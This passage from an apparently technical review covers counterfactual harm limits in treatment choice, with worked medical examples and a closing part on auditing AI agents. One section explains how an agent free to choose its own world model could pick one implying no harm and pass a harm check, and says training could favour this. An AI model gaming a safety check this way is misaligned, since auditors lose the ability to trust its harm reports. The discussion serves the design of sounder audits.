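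In a simulation with up to 10,000 patients, more data at first brought the minimax-regret policy closer to the oracle. When harm and benefit were weighted differently, the improvement eventually stopped, because no amount of data could show how each patient's two potential outcomes were paired.

### Treating a fraction of patients

A regulator who can approve a treatment for some patients chosen at random can reduce the largest regret further. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) considers a planner who knows the average result of each treatment only as a range. When either treatment could turn out better, the minimax-regret solution is to treat some but not all of the population. In the running example, the fraction treated is 1.5/λ whenever λ is above 1.5. At λ = 3, the regulator would treat half of the patients. The largest regret would then be 0.15, whether the treatment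 proved harmless or as harmful as possible, compared with 0.3 for treating everybody or nobody.

This hedges the regulator's risk, but it is hard to justify to patients, half of whom miss the treatment because of a coin toss. According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), infinitely many rules can achieve the smallest maximum regret when the range is wide compared with the sampling error. Two of these rules may recommend different actions on the same data.

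### Averaging over a prior

A Bayesian regulator would assign a probability to each possible level of harm and choose the action with the higher expected utility. Since the penalty is proportional to the harm, only the average harm under those probabilities matters. If the regulator thinks every value between 0 and 20% is equally likely, the average is 10%, and it treats when λ is below 3. A regulator who is 90% sure that the treatment is harmless, and otherwise expects 20% harm, has an average of 2% and treats when λ is below 15.

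The following table compares the rules on the running example.

| Rule | Harm it in effect assumes | Approves if λ is |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 20% | below 1.5 |
| Minimax regret, all or nobody | 10% | below 3 |
| Average over a prior | the prior average, m | below 0.3/m |
| Proven harm only | 0% | at any value |

Bayesians who start with different beliefs about the harm may never agree, even with the additional data that would normally bring them to agreement, because every level of harm in the range makes the trial results equally probable. A larger trial can estimate the ends of the range more precisely, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the values inside. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2022), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, warn that a Bayesian decision about a quantity known only as a range depends on the prior even with unlimited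 data. A prior based on pharmacology is still better than none, provided that the regulator states it openly so that others can dispute it.

Christensen and colleagues prefer to apply minimax regret to whatever the data leave open and to average over the sampling error. The simplest alternative is to treat the estimated ends of the range as exact, but that ignores how precise the estimates are. In their example of whether to offer job training to young people in Germany, the two approaches gave different advice for some groups.

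### Choosing whom to treat

A regulator can often do better than approving or rejecting a treatment for everyone. In the earlier example with two equal groups, treatment raises the recovery rate in the second group but lowers it in the first. If everyone is treated, the worst-case harm is 20%, which exceeds a limit of 10%. Treating only the second group reduces the worst-case harm to 5%, which meets the limit, and raises the gain from 0.3 to 0.4. Even a regulator with a λ of 7 would approve this policy, since the gain is eight times the worst-case harm.

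When treatment benefits several groups on average, Scauda and colleagues rank them by how much recovery they gain per unit of worst-case harm. Suppose treatment raises the recovery rate from 15% to 65% in half of the population and from 55% to 95% in the other half. The first group gains more, 50 percentage points compared with 40, but treatment could harm up to 15% of its members and up to 5% of the second group. The ratio of gain to worst-case harm is therefore 3.3 for the first group and 8 for the second, so the second should have priority under this ranking.

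With a limit of 5% on worst-case harm across the whole population, the regulator can treat all of the second group, which uses half of the allowance, and a randomly chosen third of the first group. This raises recovery by 28 percentage points. If the regulator started instead with the first group, which gains more from treatment, it could treat only two thirds of that group and nobody else, and recovery would rise by 17 points.

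A limit on harm also implies a value of λ, because treating every group whose ratio exceeds some number is the same as applying the worst-case rule with λ set to that number. A regulator who sets a 5% limit in this example is therefore acting as if λ were 3.3, and could check whether that is a reasonable weight to put on harm.

### Average harm and harm among the treated

Treating a random fraction of a group can keep average harm below the limit, but it doesn't make the treatment safer for those who receive it. In the running example, a regulator could meet a 10% limit on worst-case harm by treating a random half of all patients. At most 10% of the population would be harmed, but each treated patient would still face a risk of up to 20%. Jin and Egami point out that anyone can meet a limit of α on average harm by treating people at random with probability α, however dangerous the treatment.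 They reject this policy because it helps so few people.

A limit on the risk to each person who receives the treatment closes this loophole, because a coin toss doesn't change what happens to those it selects. But if the limit applies to the average risk among everyone treated, a doctor can still offset dangerous cases with safe ones. In the two-group example, worst-case harm is 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. A 15% limit on the average would allow one patient from the first group for every three from the second, even though treatment lowers the first group's recovery rate. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but it still might not protect every individual, since a group may include patients with an unrecorded allergy.

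Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, also limit risk among the treated, but they define it as the share of treated patients who have a bad outcome. This risk depends on only one potential outcome, so it avoids the pairing problem. The data still give only a range for it when there is unmeasured confounding or the trial participants differ from the patients whom doctors will treat. The method keeps the risk below the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if these problems are no worse than the analyst assumes.

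Everyone harmed by a treatment has a bad outcome, so a limit on bad outcomes also limits harm. But this limit also counts patients whom the treatment failed to save. Treatments 1 and 2 both have a 20% risk of a bad outcome, although one harms nobody. The limit can also exclude the patients who need treatment most. In an example from Ek and Zachariah, 80% of patients of any age have a bad outcome without treatment. With treatment, the share rises steadily from 0% at age 30 to 50% at age 80. If ages are evenly spread over this range, the best policy with a 20% limit treats nobody over 70, although treatment would reduce a 75-year-old's risk from 80% to 45%.

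### Small harms add up

Limiting the risk of harm in each decision does little to limit the total harm when there are many decisions. As Jin and Egami note, a limit of α per person allows an average of mα cases of harm among m people. An automated system that makes a million decisions with a 1% limit could therefore harm 10,000 people while keeping every decision within the limit.

Many decisions may also affect the same person. Suppose each of 100 actions has a 1% chance of harming a given person. The chance that at least one harms them is 63% if the harms are independent, 1% if the same people are vulnerable to every action, and 100% if each action harms a different 1% of people. Nobody observes which people each action harms, so outcome data alone usually can't show which case holds either. To be sure of keeping the total chance at most 1%, a regulator would have to limit each action's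 chance of harm to 0.01%.

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up penalties over time. At every step, they subtract a penalty proportional to the probability that the chosen action does worse than a reference action. In their invented example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half the cases it leaves the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery only at the first stage gives a total of 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

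Li and colleagues must assume how strongly a patient's two potential outcomes are correlated to calculate the penalty, and they recommend trying several values. If outcomes are normally distributed, an action that improves the average by half a standard deviation harms 36% of people when the correlation is zero and 13% when it is 0.9. An agent's behaviour could therefore depend as much on the assumed correlation as on its data.

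Step-by-step penalties can also miss harm that develops slowly. Li and colleagues compare only the immediate result of an action with that of the alternative, as do Richens and colleagues, who propose a similar penalty. Suppose an agent gives a patient an addictive painkiller. On the first day the patient feels better than without it, so there is no penalty. A month later, stopping the drug would cause withdrawal, so another dose still looks harmless compared with no dose. The penalty counts the addiction only if it also compares the patient's whole course with what would have happened if the agent had never given the drug.

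### When the default is dangerous

Since the default action does no harm by definition, a harm constraint always allows a doctor to do nothing if that is the default, even for a disease that kills half the people who get it.

If the treatment is already standard care and is taken as the default, the same trial supports the opposite conclusion. Withholding treatment then harms everyone who recovers only if treated, which is between 30% and 50% of patients. Even the permissive regulator would forbid this under a 10% limit, because the harm is at least 30%. The cautious regulator forbids starting the treatment when the default is no treatment and forbids stopping it when the default is treatment, although the drug and the disease are the same.

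Scauda and colleagues measure harm against the policy already in use, which suits a hospital that wants to change its practice without making current patients worse off. But a harm limit defined this way protects the existing policy, whether it is good or bad. When that policy is deadly, the regulator should at least report how many people would die under it alongside the worst-case harm of changing it.

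### When to abstain, and what to find out

Abstaining makes sense when the decision depends on the unknown pairing and more might be learned about it. In the running example, a regulator whose λ is below 1.5 has no reason to wait, because treating is better even if the harm is 20%. Above 1.5, the right decision depends on the true harm, which may be worth investigating.

Suppose λ is 2 and the regulator thinks that a harm of 0 and a harm of 20% are equally likely. Treating now is worth 0.3 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.1 per patient. If the regulator knew the true harm, it would approve the treatment in the harmless case, for a value of 0.3, and reject it in the other case, for a value of zero. The average is 0.15, which is 0.05 more than treating now, so the information is worth 0.05 per future patient. Each patient who goes untreated in the meantime loses 0.1 on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if,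 for each patient who waits, more than two future patients benefit from the answer. The case for an investigation is much stronger if doctors can keep treating patients during it.

Repeating the same trial with more patients would not provide this information. Records of patients' own choices might, for example if allergic patients avoid a drug. A test for the allergy might too, because it would show that treatment 2 kills every allergic patient and cures everyone else. But the test would not help with treatment 1, because allergic and non-allergic patients would have the same recovery rates. The range would still be 0 to 20%, and the cautious regulator would still reject a harmless drug.

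A test that predicts who will recover without treatment is more useful, because it can show either that a treatment is harmless or that it is harmful. A perfect test would identify the harm exactly, since in each group either everyone or nobody would recover untreated. An imperfect test can be enough. Suppose a test classifies half of the patients as robust, and 90% of them would recover untreated, compared with 10% of the rest.

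| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as robust: recover untreated | 90% | 90% |
| Classified as robust: recover if treated | 96% | 80% |
| Other patients: recover untreated | 10% | 10% |
| Other patients: recover if treated | 64% | 80% |
| Harm from treating everyone | 0–7% | 5–15% |

With a worst-case limit of 10%, the regulator can now approve treatment 1 for everyone and reject treatment 2 for general use. The regulator could also approve treatment 2 only for patients whom the test doesn't classify as robust. This would harm at most 5% of the population and raise the overall recovery rate by 35 percentage points, more than giving either treatment to everyone would.

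## What have harm constraints cost and prevented when applied to data?

### A lower dose of an antipsychotic

In 2022, Richens and colleagues used their harm penalty to choose a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took the dose-response curve from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five randomized trials in schizoaffective patients. The trials measured symptoms on a scale that sums 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. On the combined curve, the average improvement over placebo peaks at 10.4 points, at a dose of 19.3 mg a day.

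An agent that maximizes the average effect chooses 19.3 mg. Richens and colleagues took a dose of zero as the default and found that an agent with a harm aversion (λ) of 100 chooses 17.3 mg. They also report that a lower dose can reduce harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect. Their formula for expected harm shows that this result corresponds to a dose of about 16.3 mg, not 17.3 mg.

| Daily dose | Average improvement | Expected harm | Change in effect | Change in harm |
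|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 points | 0.0052 points | – | – |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 points | 0.0012 points | −0.9% | −77% |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 points | 0.0005 points | −2% | −90% |

The percentages are large because there was so little harm to begin with. Lowering the dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg reduces average improvement by 0.09 points and harm by 0.004 points, so about 23 points of improvement are lost for each point of harm avoided.

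Even these small figures depend on a doubtful reading of the trials. In the model, patients' responses to the drug vary around an average curve, and the drug harms the 0.4% of patients whose response to 19.3 mg is negative. Richens and colleagues took the amount of variation from Crippa and Orsini, but those numbers describe how precisely the five trials estimated the average curve, not how much patients differ. With enough further trials, the calculated harm would shrink to zero however many patients the drug harmed.

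Richens and colleagues also assumed, for simplicity, that the errors in the curve's two coefficients are independent, but Crippa and Orsini report that these errors partly cancel. Accounting for this cancellation reduces the expected harm at 19.3 mg to less than a billionth of a point.

The true harm could be far larger. Patients' scores in the trials had standard deviations of 18 to 29 points. If the standard deviation is 25 both with and without the drug, the standard deviation of the drug's effect on individual patients could be anywhere from 0 to 50, depending on how patients' outcomes with the drug are correlated with their outcomes without it. If that standard deviation were 10, the drug would make 15% of patients worse, and the expected harm would be about 150 times the figure in the table.

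Richens and colleagues then compare harm aversion with risk aversion, which penalizes variance. They change the model so that outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and less at higher doses. A risk-averse agent still chooses a dose below 19.3 mg, and they state that this lower dose now does more harm as well as less good. Whether it does more harm depends on how each patient's outcomes at different doses are paired. If the added variation is a separate trait of each patient, as their equation implies, expected harm is 0.63 points at 17.3 mg and 0.87 at 19.3 mg, so the lower dose is less harmful. If all the variation comes from a single trait, as in their general formula for harm, the figures are 0.14 and 0.10, so the lower dose is more harmful. Trials could not distinguish the two versions, because both give the same distribution of outcomes at each dose.

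The experiment therefore demonstrates well how a harm penalty changes a decision, but it doesn't show how much harm a lower dose of aripiprazole would prevent.

### A limit that relied on an assumption

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion*, limit harm instead of penalizing it. They look for the policy with the best average outcome among those that harm no more than a set share of people. To narrow the bounds, they assume non-negative dependence between each person's two outcomes. Ek and Zachariah object that nobody can verify this assumption.

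Under this assumption, a regulator with a 10% limit could approve the treatment in the running example. But if the assumption is false, the treatment might harm twice as many patients as the limit allows.

Jin and Egami tested the 2023 method on simulated data in which the assumption was false. The method's policies harmed far more people than the 10% limit allowed. These simulations show that the method's safety depends on the assumption, but not how often the assumption fails in real populations.

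### Moving patients straight to the best treatment

In August 2026, Scauda and colleagues published a method that ranks groups by average gain per unit of worst-case harm, to get the best average outcome under a cap on that harm. With more than two treatments, the method must also determine which treatment each group moves to.

Their example has two groups of patients and three treatments, A, B and C. B works best for the first group and C for the second.

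| Patients | Success now | Success with best treatment | Worst-case harm | Score | Score under non-negative dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, on A | 15% | 65% | 15% | 3.33 | 9.52 |
| Group 1, on C | 20% | 65% | 20% | 2.25 | 6.43 |
| Group 2, on A | 55% | 95% | 5% | 8.00 | 14.55 |
| Group 2, on B | 65% | 95% | 5% | 6.00 | 9.23 |

For the patients in the first row, the score is 0.50/0.15, or 3.33. Under non-negative dependence, at most 35% of those who are doing well now would do badly after the switch. The harm is then at most 0.15 × 0.35, or 5.25%, and the score rises to 9.52. These patients have the most to gain on average, but they rank third without the dependence assumption and second with it.

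Scauda and colleagues prove that, when there are only two outcomes, the best policy moves patients straight to the best treatment for their group, which they call leapfrogging. For example, moving the second group from A to B would raise its success rate by 10 percentage points and could harm up to 35% of those patients. Moving them directly to C would raise it by 40 points and could harm at most 5%. The direct move can harm fewer patients because a treatment can only harm people who do badly on it, and fewer people do badly on C than on B.

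Leapfrogging can fail when outcomes come in degrees. In another of their examples, 30% of patients score 2 on their current treatment and the rest score 0. A second treatment gives everyone a score of 1, and a third gives 60% a score of 2 and the rest 0. The third has a higher average score than the second (1.2 versus 1) but also a higher worst-case harm (0.6 points per patient versus 0.3), so a cautious doctor could reasonably prefer the second.

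The example with three treatments also shows how much a cap can reduce the gain in the success rate. Suppose each group is spread evenly over the three treatments and the groups are the same size, as Scauda and colleagues assume. Moving everyone to the best treatment would raise the overall success rate by 27.5 percentage points, with a worst-case harm of 7.5%. Under a cap of 2.5%, the best policy gains only 14.4 points. A policy that started with the largest average gains would reach the cap after gaining 8.3 points.

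Much of this loss comes from not knowing how the outcomes are paired. If we could assume non-negative dependence, the same 2.5% cap would allow a gain of 24.0 points. But if that assumption were wrong, the resulting policy could harm up to 6% of patients, more than twice the cap.

### The I-SPY2 breast cancer trial

Scauda and colleagues applied their scores to I-SPY2, an ongoing trial that compares several drugs given to breast cancer patients before surgery. They used data on 987 patients who received one of nine experimental treatments or the control treatment. The outcome was a complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remained at surgery. They divided patients into four subtypes by whether the tumour had hormone receptors and whether it had high levels of a protein called HER2.

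The scores rank combinations of treatment and subtype by how urgently patients should move to a better treatment, which could help investigators decide which combinations to stop testing. Among triple-negative patients, whose tumours have neither feature, 16 of 85 (19%) had a complete response on the control treatment, compared with 19 of 29 (66%) on pembrolizumab. If those rates are accurate, switching from the control treatment to pembrolizumab would raise the response rate by 47 percentage points, but it could prevent a response in up to 19% of these patients.

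Ranking by average gain and ranking by the score that assumes non-negative dependence both put only this combination in the top tier. The worst-case score adds two more, one of which is the control treatment for patients whose tumours have high HER2 but no hormone receptors. Their response rate was 42% on the control treatment and 80% on the best alternative, but these rates come from only 12 and 15 patients.

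The rankings are very uncertain. Scauda and colleagues placed one combination above another if it had a more than 70% probability of having the higher score, which is a lenient standard. When they simulated trials of the same size, the estimated top three and top six contained only about half of the correct combinations. Even with unlimited data, the ranking would depend on the choice of score. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the ranking by average gain had an agreement of 0.83 with the ranking by the non-negative dependence score and 0.61 with the ranking by the worst-case score.

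The reanalysis doesn't estimate how much harm a cap would prevent or how many responses would be lost. The crude response rates may not be comparable, because the trial offered different treatments at different times and changed patients' chances of receiving them as results came in. Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and warn against using it as clinical advice. The analysis considers only whether the cancer responded, so severe side effects would not count as harm.

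### Testing each person for harm

Jin and Egami published their method of testing each new person for harm, which they call conformal policy learning, in September 2026.

Normally, investigators would calibrate such a test on people known to have been harmed, but nobody can identify those people. Jin and Egami instead flag every trial participant whom the treatment might harm, meaning treated participants who had a bad outcome and untreated participants who had a good one. Anyone the treatment would harm gets a flag in either group, because they do badly with treatment and well without it. The flags therefore never understate the harm, but they can overstate it because many other people get flags too.

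In a trial that treats half of its participants, the version designed to achieve the best average outcome works as follows.

1. Use one part of the data to predict how people with different characteristics would do with and without treatment. Give each person a score, which is the predicted gain divided by the worst-case harm.
2. In another part of the data, keep whichever participants are less likely to have flags. For example, if 10% of a certain kind of person do well untreated and 70% do badly when treated, keep only the untreated ones.
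3. For each new person, count the flagged participants whose scores are at least as good as theirs. Add one, and divide by one more than the number of participants kept. The result is the p-value.
4. Treat the person if the p-value is no higher than the harm limit and the predicted gain is positive.

With 1,000 participants kept and a limit of 2.5%, the method treats a new person only if at most 24 flagged participants have scores at least as good as that person's.

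We can see why this limits harm by lining up the new person and the 1,000 participants from the best score to the worst. If the treatment would harm the new person, the method treats them only if they are among the first 25 people in the line whom it would harm. The new person comes from the same population as the participants, so they are equally likely to be any of the 1,001 people, and the probability that they are one of those 25 is at most 25/1,001, or just under 2.5%.

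This argument doesn't require accurate predictions or a large sample. Bad predictions only make the method treat the wrong people, or fewer people than it safely could. If the predictions become accurate as the data grow, the average outcome approaches the best any policy can achieve under the same worst-case limit. With data from outside a trial, investigators must estimate each person's chance of treatment, so the guarantee is only approximate and requires good estimates of either those chances or the outcomes.

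The 2.5% is an average over possible trials as well as possible patients, so an unlucky trial could produce a policy that exceeds the limit. Ek and Zachariah's method offers more protection against this because its guarantee applies to the particular policy it produces, but it limits bad outcomes, not counterfactual harm.

Jin and Egami ran simulations with a 10% limit on harm, where they knew everyone's potential outcomes and could count the people harmed. Their method kept harm close to the limit and achieved nearly the best possible average outcome. A common method that ignores harm far exceeded the limit, as did a simpler method that treated the estimated worst-case harm as exact.

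### An AI that argues against conspiracy theories

Jin and Egami then applied their method to an experiment with ChatGPT by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. The treated group then had a conversation with ChatGPT designed to reduce that belief, while the control group had a neutral conversation. In the original study, the persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

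In their reanalysis, Jin and Egami counted the outcome as good if a participant's belief score was below 50 after the conversation. The treatment harms someone whose score would be below 50 after a neutral conversation but 50 or higher after a persuasive one. They set a 2.5% limit on harm and tested the method on 667 participants whose data they had not used to build it. One version of the method is designed to achieve the best average outcome, and the other to treat as many people as possible.

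| Rule | People treated | Estimated worst-case harm | Belief below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| 2.5% limit, best average outcome | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| 2.5% limit, most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The limit still allows the AI to talk to more than 90% of people. The main results cover only this limit, but the estimate for treating everyone suggests that a limit of 4% would exclude nobody. A limit of zero would exclude everyone, because the p-value can never be zero.

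Participants' characteristics made this possible. From the overall rates alone, the worst-case harm would be 10%, because 10% of participants would have a belief score below 50 without the treatment. The method mainly selected people who began with a firm belief. Few of them would have scored below 50 after a neutral conversation, so the persuasive one could harm few of them. Familiarity with AI and trust in it made little difference to who was selected.

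Compared with treating everyone, the version that aims for the best average outcome excludes 62 people, and about 13 fewer people end up with a score below 50. In return, it avoids at most about 10 cases of harm, and possibly none. On these figures, the exclusions make sense only for someone with a λ of at least 1.4. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 1 percentage point for harm and 2 points for the share with a score below 50.

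The cutoff of 50 also leaves out some changes that people might consider harmful. If the conversation strengthened someone's belief from 60 to 95, the analysis would not count it as harm, but it would count harm to a person who scored 51 when they would otherwise have scored 49.

### What caution cost

The cost of caution varies widely among the cases that give figures for both harm and benefit.

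| Case | Average benefit given up | Reduction in harm | Basis for the harm figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aripiprazole, 17.3 mg instead of 19.3 mg | 0.9% | From 0.005 to 0.001 points | A fitted model |
| Conspiracy beliefs, 2.5% limit | 11% | From at most 3.9% of people to at most 2.5% | Bounds using participants' characteristics |
| Three treatments (invented), 2.5% cap | 48% | From at most 7.5% of patients to at most 2.5% | Bounds from exact success rates |

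Caution sacrificed little benefit with aripiprazole because the dose-response curve is almost flat near its peak, so a slightly lower dose works nearly as well. In the conspiracy study, the limit was not far below the worst-case harm of treating everyone, and the method could meet it by excluding the few people with the worst ratio of gain to possible harm. The limit in the invented example was only a third of the worst-case harm, so the policy had to leave out many patients who stood to gain a lot. A much stricter limit on the persuasive AI would also have sacrificed more benefit for each case of possible harm avoided, because the method would have had to exclude people with increasingly good ratios.

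Limiting bad outcomes instead of counterfactual harm can also increase bad outcomes overall. In Ek and Zachariah's invented example, excluding everyone over 70 to meet the 20% limit raises the share of all patients with a bad outcome from 25% to 32%.

None of these studies put its policy into practice. Investigators could do so by randomly assigning clinics to a policy with or without a harm limit. They could then measure how much the limit worsens the average outcome by comparing the two groups, but they could still only give a range for the number of people it saved from harm.

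## What do these limits mean for auditing an AI agent?

An auditor may want to know how much harm an AI agent expects to do. An agent that gives a drug expecting to kill one patient in five is more worrying than one that expects to kill nobody, even if both agents' patients do equally well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much an observer can infer about such expectations from an agent's decisions and their results.

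Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility according to an internal structural causal model, its "world model". The observer can't inspect this model but assumes that it correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions. They call such an agent grounded. In the running example, a grounded agent's model predicts a recovery rate of 80% with treatment and 50% without it. Grounding doesn't determine how the model pairs the treated and untreated outcomes in the same patient.

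### The harm an agent expects

Bellot and colleagues define the counterfactual harm gap as the average, under the agent's model, of max(0, Y(0) − Y(1)), where Y(0) is the outcome under the default and Y(1) is the outcome under the action. When each outcome is either 0 or 1, the gap is the probability of harm under the agent's model.

Grounding fixes the model's two recovery rates, p0 and p1, so the usual bounds apply:

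max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ harm gap ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

In the running example, the agent may expect to harm anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. Watching it treat more patients will not narrow this range.

Bellot and colleagues' printed theorem doesn't match their definition. It gives the gap a lower limit of max(0, p0 + p1 − 1) and an upper limit of min(p0, p1), which are 30% and 50% in the running example. Those are the limits on the share of patients who recover either way. The proof in their appendix correctly reduces the gap to the probability of doing well under the default and badly under the action, but then applies the limits for doing well under both. The preprint and the conference version contain the same slip, and replacing p1 with 1 − p1 corrects it.

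An auditor who used the printed formula could get the opposite of the right answer. Suppose 90% of patients recover untreated. If everyone recovers with a drug, the printed formula gives a harm of 90%, although the drug can't harm anyone. If the drug kills everyone, the formula gives zero. The error in the formula doesn't affect the conclusion that an agent's behaviour puts bounds on how much harm it expects but doesn't determine the exact amount.

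### Fairness is harder to infer

Behaviour reveals even less about fairness, as Bellot and colleagues define it. Their counterfactual fairness gap compares how members of one group fare under a decision with how the same people would have fared, according to the agent's model, had they belonged to another group. They say an agent "intends" to be fair if this gap is zero for every decision in every context.

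Suppose 70% of the patients in one group recover. The model might imply that everyone in that group would have recovered as members of the other group, or that no one would have. The fairness gap could be anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. Whatever the recovery rate, the range is 100 points wide and includes zero, so an observer can never conclude that the agent intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

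The harm gap has narrower limits because the observer sees what happens under both decisions. Nobody in the record has had their group changed, and the two groups may differ in other ways that affect recovery. Randomly assigning the attribute in an experiment could remove this problem. Researchers can randomize the name on a job application but not a patient's age.

Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which compares average outcomes when the group changes and every other recorded characteristic stays the same. They say that behaviour can bound this measure, though not the first one. But with two groups, the width of their range is 2 minus the share of people who have the given characteristics. The range is therefore at least 100 percentage points wide, and for characteristics that 10% of people share, it is 190 points wide out of a possible 200.

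### When the agent's model is slightly wrong

Real agents are unlikely to predict every outcome correctly, so Bellot and colleagues let the model's probabilities differ from the observed ones by up to a set amount. If each recovery rate in the running example could be wrong by 10 percentage points, the agent might expect 60% of patients to recover untreated and 70% to recover with treatment. The harm it expects could then be as high as 30%, up from 20%.

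The same uncertainty affects predictions of what the agent will do next. In an invented example, 60% of patients do well on one drug and 40% on another. Two world models fit the record exactly, but they disagree about what would happen if an intervention gave every patient high blood pressure. Under one model, the first drug would succeed in 80% of patients and the second in 20%, while under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. Two agents with these different models would then choose different drugs, even though their past behaviour had been identical.

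In this example, a grounded agent can believe that the first drug would do at most 40 percentage points worse than the second. When the model's probabilities can be wrong by 10 points, Bellot and colleagues put the limit at 55. They found this figure by sampling nearby probabilities, which can miss the extreme case. Their formula allows a limit of 60.

Grounding also covers only decisions that appear in the record. If the agent has never given the treatment, the observer knows only that half of patients recover without it, and the harm the agent expects from treating could be anything from 0 to 50%. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a related result about agents that plan with a world model. It constructs environments that produce identical records over any number of episodes, although the reward the agent loses to errors in its model ranges from zero to a fixed maximum. The model can be exactly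 right about everything the agent does and wrong only about actions it never tries.

### A causal version of harm

Bellot and colleagues offer a second measure of harm for people who prefer definitions based on causation. It is the probability that the action would produce a bad outcome in someone who received the default and did well. Tian and Pearl call this kind of quantity the probability of sufficiency.

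This measure still depends on the unknown pairing. Half of the patients in the running example do well without treatment, and the treatment would harm between 0 and 20% of all patients, so it would harm between 0 and 40% of that half. Despite its name, the measure is quite different from the definition of actual causation that Beckers and colleagues use. Their definition applies to an action someone actually took and allows other facts to stay fixed. It also needs a causal model, so the problem of which model to use remains.

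### Looking inside the agent

An auditor may not be able to avoid these limits by examining the agent's world model directly. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that any agent able to generalize to goals that take several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the agent's policy. But a predictive model gives the probability of each result under each action, and it need not specify what would have happened to the same person under a different action.

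*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a model trained only on what happened isn't enough to answer such questions. Its example is a boat in an unknown current. The boat's final position after one trip gives information about the current, which should help determine where the boat would have ended up on another heading. A standard world model doesn't use that information and still predicts an average over all currents.

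The proposed solution assumes that, to a first approximation, changing the action changes the outcome by the same amount in every case. This seems reasonable for a boat, since a current pushes it in much the same way on any heading. For a drug that helps on average, it means assuming that the drug harms nobody, so an agent using such a model would calculate zero harm even for treatment 2.

Qi and Xiong (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, show how far two models of this kind can disagree about harm. In their example, each of two treatments leads to one of three intermediate health states with equal probability, and half of the patients in each state have a bad outcome. Two models can agree on all of these figures, yet under one, switching treatments harms nobody, and under the other, it harms a third of patients. They conclude that checking a patient simulator's predictions is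 not enough to justify trusting its harm figures, even if the simulator can replay the same random numbers.

### Letting the agent choose the model

Suppose a rule forbids an agent to take any action that, according to the agent's own model, would harm more than 5% of patients. One model of the treatment in the running example gives a harm of 0, another 10% and a third 20%. All three fit every possible trial of the treatment. An agent that is free to choose its model can adopt the first and pass the check, even if the treatment works like treatment 2 and the true figure is 10%.

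No one has shown an AI agent doing this in the studies discussed here, but the mathematics implies that one could, even without intending to deceive. If developers rewarded an agent for completing tasks and penalized it for failing the check, training could favour models that imply little harm, because outcome data would never contradict them.

A rule that limits harm therefore has to state which models to consider and whether an action must stay within the limit under all of them or just one. If one is enough, the rule limits only proven harm and will almost never stop an agent that already maximizes average outcomes. Requiring all of them gives the worst-case rule, which also forbids many harmless actions. The rule could instead name a single model, but someone would have to defend how that model pairs outcomes, using evidence from outside the trial.

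Requiring every model to pass is not enough if the agent can decide which models belong on the list. In Qi and Xiong's example, the outcome rates alone allow a harm of up to 50%. The maximum falls to a third if two assumptions hold:

- the treatment affects the final outcome only through the intermediate state;
- the chance factors that determine the intermediate state are independent of those that determine the final outcome.

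With three states and two possible outcomes, at least two of the states must lead to the same outcome for each patient. The switch can therefore change the outcome for at most two thirds of patients. Since the average outcome is the same under both treatments, at most one third can be worse off.

An agent could use these assumptions to pass a check that it would otherwise fail. Qi and Xiong suggest stating how badly each assumption might be violated and reporting how the range changes. In the example, ρ limits the dependence between the stages, and δ limits the chance that the same state would lead to different outcomes under the two treatments. The maximum harm is then 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2, capped at 50%. When ρ and δ are both 5%, the maximum is about 38%. Once they add up to a third, it reaches 50%, the same as without the assumptions. The right values of ρ and δ generally can't be learned from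 outcome data, so whoever writes the rule should set them, not the agent.

### Decisions with many steps

Most AI agents take a series of actions, and an auditor may want to know whether a different series would have prevented an accident. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti study this question in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), using a standard model called a Markov decision process. In this model, a system moves from state to state, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state and the agent's action. From a record of what happened, they calculate the range of probabilities for what would have happened under different actions, across every causal model that fits the process.

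The answer can be completely undetermined even for a single step. In one of the paper's examples, a system in state 0 can move to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and it moves to state 1. Had it started in state 1, it would have had a 40% chance of moving to state 0 and a 60% chance of moving to state 2. The chance factors behind the observed move, which have a total probability of 40%, could be exactly those that lead from state 1 to state 0, or they could all be among those that lead from state 1 to state 2. Given the observed move, the probability that the system would have moved from state 1 to state 0 could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, and the same is true for state 2.

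Researchers often avoid such ranges by assuming a particular causal model. The usual choice is the Gumbel-max model, which adds a random number to each possible next state's score and selects the state with the highest total. It reuses the same random numbers when the action changes. This model gives a probability of 35% for state 0 and 65% for state 2.

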